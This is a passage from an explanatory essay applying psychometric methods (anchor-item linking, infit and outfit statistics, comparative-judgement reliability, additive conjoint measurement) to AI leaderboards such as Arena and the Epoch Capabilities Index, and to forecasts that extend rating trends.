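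A school would drop the baseball question because baseball has nothing to do with mathematics, but Arena has no such reason to drop coding prompts. It could instead publish the δ terms, which would show users when a small overall lead depends on the mix of prompts.

### Linking one grade to the next

Schools also need to compare pupils who took different tests. A third-grader and a sixth-grader can't usefully take the same test, so testers use a method called vertical linking. They give neighboring grades some of the same questions, called anchor items, and use the answers to put all the scores on one scale.

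In *Vertical Scaling and Growth Using mirt*, Briggs simulates 1,000 pupils in each of grades 3 to 6. Each grade takes 20 questions and shares ten with the next grade. Briggs first fits a Rasch model to each grade separately, setting the average ability in each to zero. The questions shared by grades 3 and 4 then look 0.82 units easier on the grade 4 scale. Since the questions are the same, the grade 4 pupils must be 0.82 units better on average. The next two links add 0.57 and 0.40, which puts the grade 6 average at 1.78 on the grade 3 scale, close to the simulation's true value of 1.80.

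The method assumes that an anchor item is equally difficult for pupils of equal ability, whichever grade they are in. If fourth-graders have just studied fractions, an anchor item on fractions will exaggerate their general progress. The method therefore requires checking anchor items for differential item functioning (DIF) between grades.

Errors build up along the chain. If nine links each have an independent margin of ±5 rating points, the whole chain has a margin of ±15. A bias of only 2 points in the same direction at every link adds up to 18 points, and more data won't reduce it.

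In *Equating Test Scores with Different Linkage Plans Using IRT Observed-Score Equating*, Wiberg compared direct links between tests with chains of two and three links. In her simulations, the longest chain always had the largest errors. On real data from four rounds of the Swedish college admissions test, the choice of links made little difference because the score distributions were similar in all four. Wiberg also cites earlier work in which linking a new test to two or three old ones gave more stable results than linking it to one.

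Even a precise chain may not have equal units. Schafer, writing about growth scales for schools, notes that a year's growth differs between grades and between achievement levels, and concludes that readings that assume equal units across grades "are not grounded".

Linking tests is easier for language models than for children because an old model can take a new test without having changed since the last one. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) links sets of questions by having the same models, between 3,467 and 4,680 of them depending on the benchmark, answer every question, so it doesn't need a chain of links. Models stronger than any in the original group are harder to place on the scale. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) keeps only anchor questions that at least one reference model answers correctly 20% to 80% of the time, so there may be few at a much stronger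 model's level. The method then generates harder questions and links them to the existing scale.

Arena could use unchanged old models as anchors. Suppose ten of them, spread evenly over 200 rating points, each collect 18,500 votes against opponents from 2025 and another 18,500 against opponents from 2026. Arena would fit the two sets of votes separately and compare the gaps between the anchors. The gaps should match if one curve fits every level. Gaps a fifth smaller against the newer opponents would mean that votes between strong models follow a flatter curve. With a margin of ±5 points on each rating, the comparison could detect an overall change of about 4% in the gaps. Like any test based only on votes, it could not detect a change of unit that preserves additivity.

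### Fit statistics near the top

Psychometricians also check whether answers are about as unpredictable as the model predicts. For each answer, they take the difference between the result (1 or 0) and the predicted probability p, square it, and divide by p(1 − p). If the model fits, the average is about 1. An average above 1 means the answers are more erratic than predicted, and an average below 1 means they are more regular. The plain average is called outfit. A version called infit gives more weight to questions near the test-taker's level.

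*Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) applied these statistics to a questionnaire that language models filled in as if they were human respondents. In each part of the questionnaire, six of the seven questions had an infit below 0.70, so the simulated answers were much more regular than the Rasch model predicts.

The same statistics are nearly useless for votes between closely matched models. In the table, the real gaps are assumed to be a fifth smaller than the rated ones.

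| Rating gap | Predicted win rate | Actual win rate | Average squared residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 52.9% | 52.3% | 1.001 |
| 200 | 76.0% | 71.5% | 1.13 |
| 400 | 90.9% | 86.3% | 1.45 |

When the prediction is 50%, a win and a loss are equally surprising, so every vote scores exactly 1. A leaderboard that reported fit by strength level would therefore show its best fit at the top, even if the curve were wrong everywhere. It would be better to leave the residuals unsquared and check whether favorites win less often than predicted within each band, as Sonas did for chess. At a gap of 20 points, that again takes about 29,000 votes.

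### Ranking essays by pairs

Exam boards have used a method very close to Arena's, called comparative judgement. Examiners read two essays at a time and say which is better, and a program turns their choices into a scale. Examiners find it easier to compare essays than to agree on marks, as people do when judging chatbots.

The usual measure of quality is scale separation reliability:

reliability = (variance of the estimates − average squared standard error) ÷ variance of the estimates

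Adaptive versions of pairwise comparison save time by pairing essays that have done about equally well so far. Their users reported very high reliability, which is supposed to be the share of the spread in scores that reflects real differences between essays.

*The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can produce a reliability above 0.8 from random data. Suppose, as an extreme case, that 16 essays are equally good and examiners choose between them at random. Eight essays win their first comparison. If later rounds pair winners only with winners and losers only with losers, the two groups meet only in the first round, where one group won every comparison. The fitted scale will place that group far above the other, however many comparisons follow. The reliability formula then counts the gap as a real difference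 in quality, although it came from luck in the first round.

Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, found the same problem with real English essays. Reliability was 0.97 in the adaptive study, but 0.82 when examiners compared every essay in a subset with every other. A separate study without adaptive pairing had a reliability of only 0.70, yet its scale agreed slightly better with the principal examiner's marks.

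The inflation probably doesn't affect Arena much. Arena doesn't restrict a model to opponents with similar results, and a model needs 1,000 votes to be listed, which gives a margin of about ±22 points if its opponents are varied. An arena that matched new models only with close rivals from the first vote would be at much greater risk. Xu and colleagues' shortcut for AlpacaEval does choose close opponents, but those opponents already have ratings from a full round robin, so a new model's lucky start can't distort their ratings.

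Reliability coefficients have other weaknesses that do apply at the top of a leaderboard. Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma report in *On the bias and stability of the results of comparative judgment* that earlier research found the coefficient may also be too high when raters apply different standards or when the true variance is below one. A variance of one corresponds to a standard deviation of 174 points on the Elo scale, while the standard deviation of November's top ten was 9 points.

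Readers would also learn little about the leaders from a coefficient for the whole table. With margins of ±10, the formula gives 0.99 for 300 models spread evenly over 238 points, but 0.66 for the top ten. *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, by Kinnear, Jones and Davies, describes another common measure, split-halves reliability. To use it, Arena could divide its voters into two random groups, fit each group's votes separately, and report how well the two rankings of the top models agree.

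### What order alone can justify

All these checks start from an assumed curve. Additive conjoint measurement, which Duncan Luce and John Tukey introduced in 1964, uses only the order of the results to test whether a scale with equal intervals is justified at all. The table gives the chance that each of three models answers each of three questions correctly.

| | Hard question | Medium question | Easy question |
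|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 27% | 55% | 80% |
| Model B | 50% | 77% | 92% |
| Model C | 69% | 88% | 96% |

In this table, the models have the same order on every question, and the questions have the same order for every model, so it meets the first condition. The harder condition, double cancellation, involves comparisons across both rows and columns.

- A does better on the medium question than B does on the hard one (55% against 50%).
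- B does better on the easy question than C does on the medium one (92% against 88%).
- So A must do better on the easy question than C does on the hard one (80% against 69%).

To see why, suppose each chance depends only on ability plus easiness. The first two lines then say

A + medium > B + hard

B + easy > C + medium

Adding them and canceling B and "medium" from both sides leaves A + easy > C + hard, which is the third line.

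If C's chance on the hard question were 85% instead of 69%, the models and questions would keep their order, but A's 80% on the easy question would be too low. No choice of abilities, difficulties and curve could produce this table, because the argument doesn't depend on the curve's shape.

If every such condition holds, and there are enough models and questions to fill in the intermediate levels, the scale is an interval scale, meaning that only its zero and its unit are arbitrary. Three models and three questions can be enough to refute additivity, but they are far too few to establish equal intervals.

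For votes, the columns would be opponents instead of questions. Testing double cancellation requires knowing the true order of several win rates. If two win rates differ by ten percentage points, each needs about 190 votes to bring the margin of error down to the size of the difference. If they differ by one point, as they often would among frontier models, each needs about 19,000 votes, or about 115,000 in total for the six win rates in the condition.

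The intervals also depend on randomness, which troubles some critics of psychometrics, notably the psychologist Joel Michell. If every question had a sharp threshold, with models above it always succeeding and models below it always failing, measurement would seem to have improved. But the results would show only the order of the models, not the distances between them. A defender can reply that a sharp threshold is simply less informative than a gradual one. This reply works if the randomness comes from ability itself, but less well if it comes from careless voters.

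### The 2026 dispute over equal units

AI forecasters argued in 2026 about whether any of the popular charts of AI progress has meaningful units. Those who defend ratings point out that Bradley-Terry strengths, before they are converted to the Elo scale, form a true scale of winning odds. When each model's strength is written as e^a, a strength of zero means losing to everyone, and doubling a model's strength doubles its odds of winning against every opponent, which is a clearer meaning than most measures of AI have.

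The critics accept this but reply that the odds of winning are different from capability. In chess the two are nearly the same, because being good at chess mostly means winning games, but most work isn't a contest. A model that beats another on 999 coding tasks out of 1,000 is not 999 times as good at coding. The odds also depend on the judge, since halving the judge's random error would double the rating gap even if the models stayed the same.

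The objection also applies to item response models, because the assumed curve sets their intervals. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a logistic curve, which treats a rise in a benchmark score from 50% to 73% as the same gain as one from 73% to 88%. With a straight line, the second gain would be two-thirds as large. The index also assumes that every benchmark has the same curve apart from its position and slope. Without that assumption, the index could rank models by capability but not determine the distances between them, because a stretched scale with reshaped curves would fit the scores equally well.

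The best defence is that changing the curve leaves the broad trends intact. Ho and colleagues fitted a clipped straight line to the data behind the index, and it explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, against 86.4% for the logistic curve. Replacing one reasonable curve with another changes some gaps between neighboring models, but critics mostly concede that GPT-4 stays far below the current leaders and the general rise remains.

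The defence is convincing about the direction of progress and about large differences, but weaker about speed. The index has a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' ranks, which contain no distances, so a high correlation between two versions of a scale is poor evidence that either has equal intervals. Speed can also depend on the choice between two equally valid scales. If the best rating rises by 100 points a year, progress looks steady, but on the scale of winning odds the same models have strengths of 1, 1.8, 3.2 and 5.6, so progress seems to accelerate. Someone who defends ratings because odds are the real scale should prefer the description in which progress accelerates.

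The same choice affects time horizons, which the evaluation group METR defines by how long a task takes a person. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6's at 719. If minutes are equal units of capability, that one update was a bigger advance than all previous progress in AI combined. Hardly anyone believes this, which is a reason to prefer the logarithm of minutes, but it doesn't show that equal steps in the logarithm are equal steps in capability.

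### Forecasts that extend the line

Some forecasts depend on ratings rising in a straight line. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, predicted benchmark scores in two steps. They drew a line through the Arena ratings of the best models over time, then fitted an S-shaped curve from rating to benchmark score:

rating = c × date + d

log-odds of success = e × rating + f

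Substituting the first formula into the second makes the log-odds linear in time. The unit of the rating cancels, since doubling every rating would double c and halve e. The forecast therefore requires both relationships to stay linear, which future data can test, but it doesn't require a rating point to represent the same amount of capability at every level.

They tested it on 38 models by fitting it to earlier releases and predicting the scores of later ones. For the best models, predictions from Arena ratings were typically off by 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predictions from the date alone and 8.2 for predictions from a summary of other benchmark scores. These tests covered few frontier models, and some looked only two months ahead.

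For January 2026, they forecast that models would score 54% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, with a simple setup and 87% with the best available supporting software. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the 87% forecast was somewhat high but within the method's typical error.

Pimpale and colleagues chose Arena ratings partly because, unlike benchmark scores, they have no maximum. But ratings without a maximum can still stop tracking benchmark performance. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5.2 are 19 points apart on the Epoch index but were one point apart on Arena in November 2026, so a forecast based on ratings would give them nearly the same score on every benchmark.

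The linear trend in Arena ratings may well continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro led in July 2025, and 16 months later the leader was rated about 85 points higher, a gain of about 64 points a year. At that pace, the leader in November 2027 should win 59% of its votes against the leader of November 2026. To turn that forecast into a benchmark score, a forecaster would have to estimate the relationship between ratings and benchmark scores again from recent models. The current top ten span only 26 points, which is too narrow a range to determine the slope.
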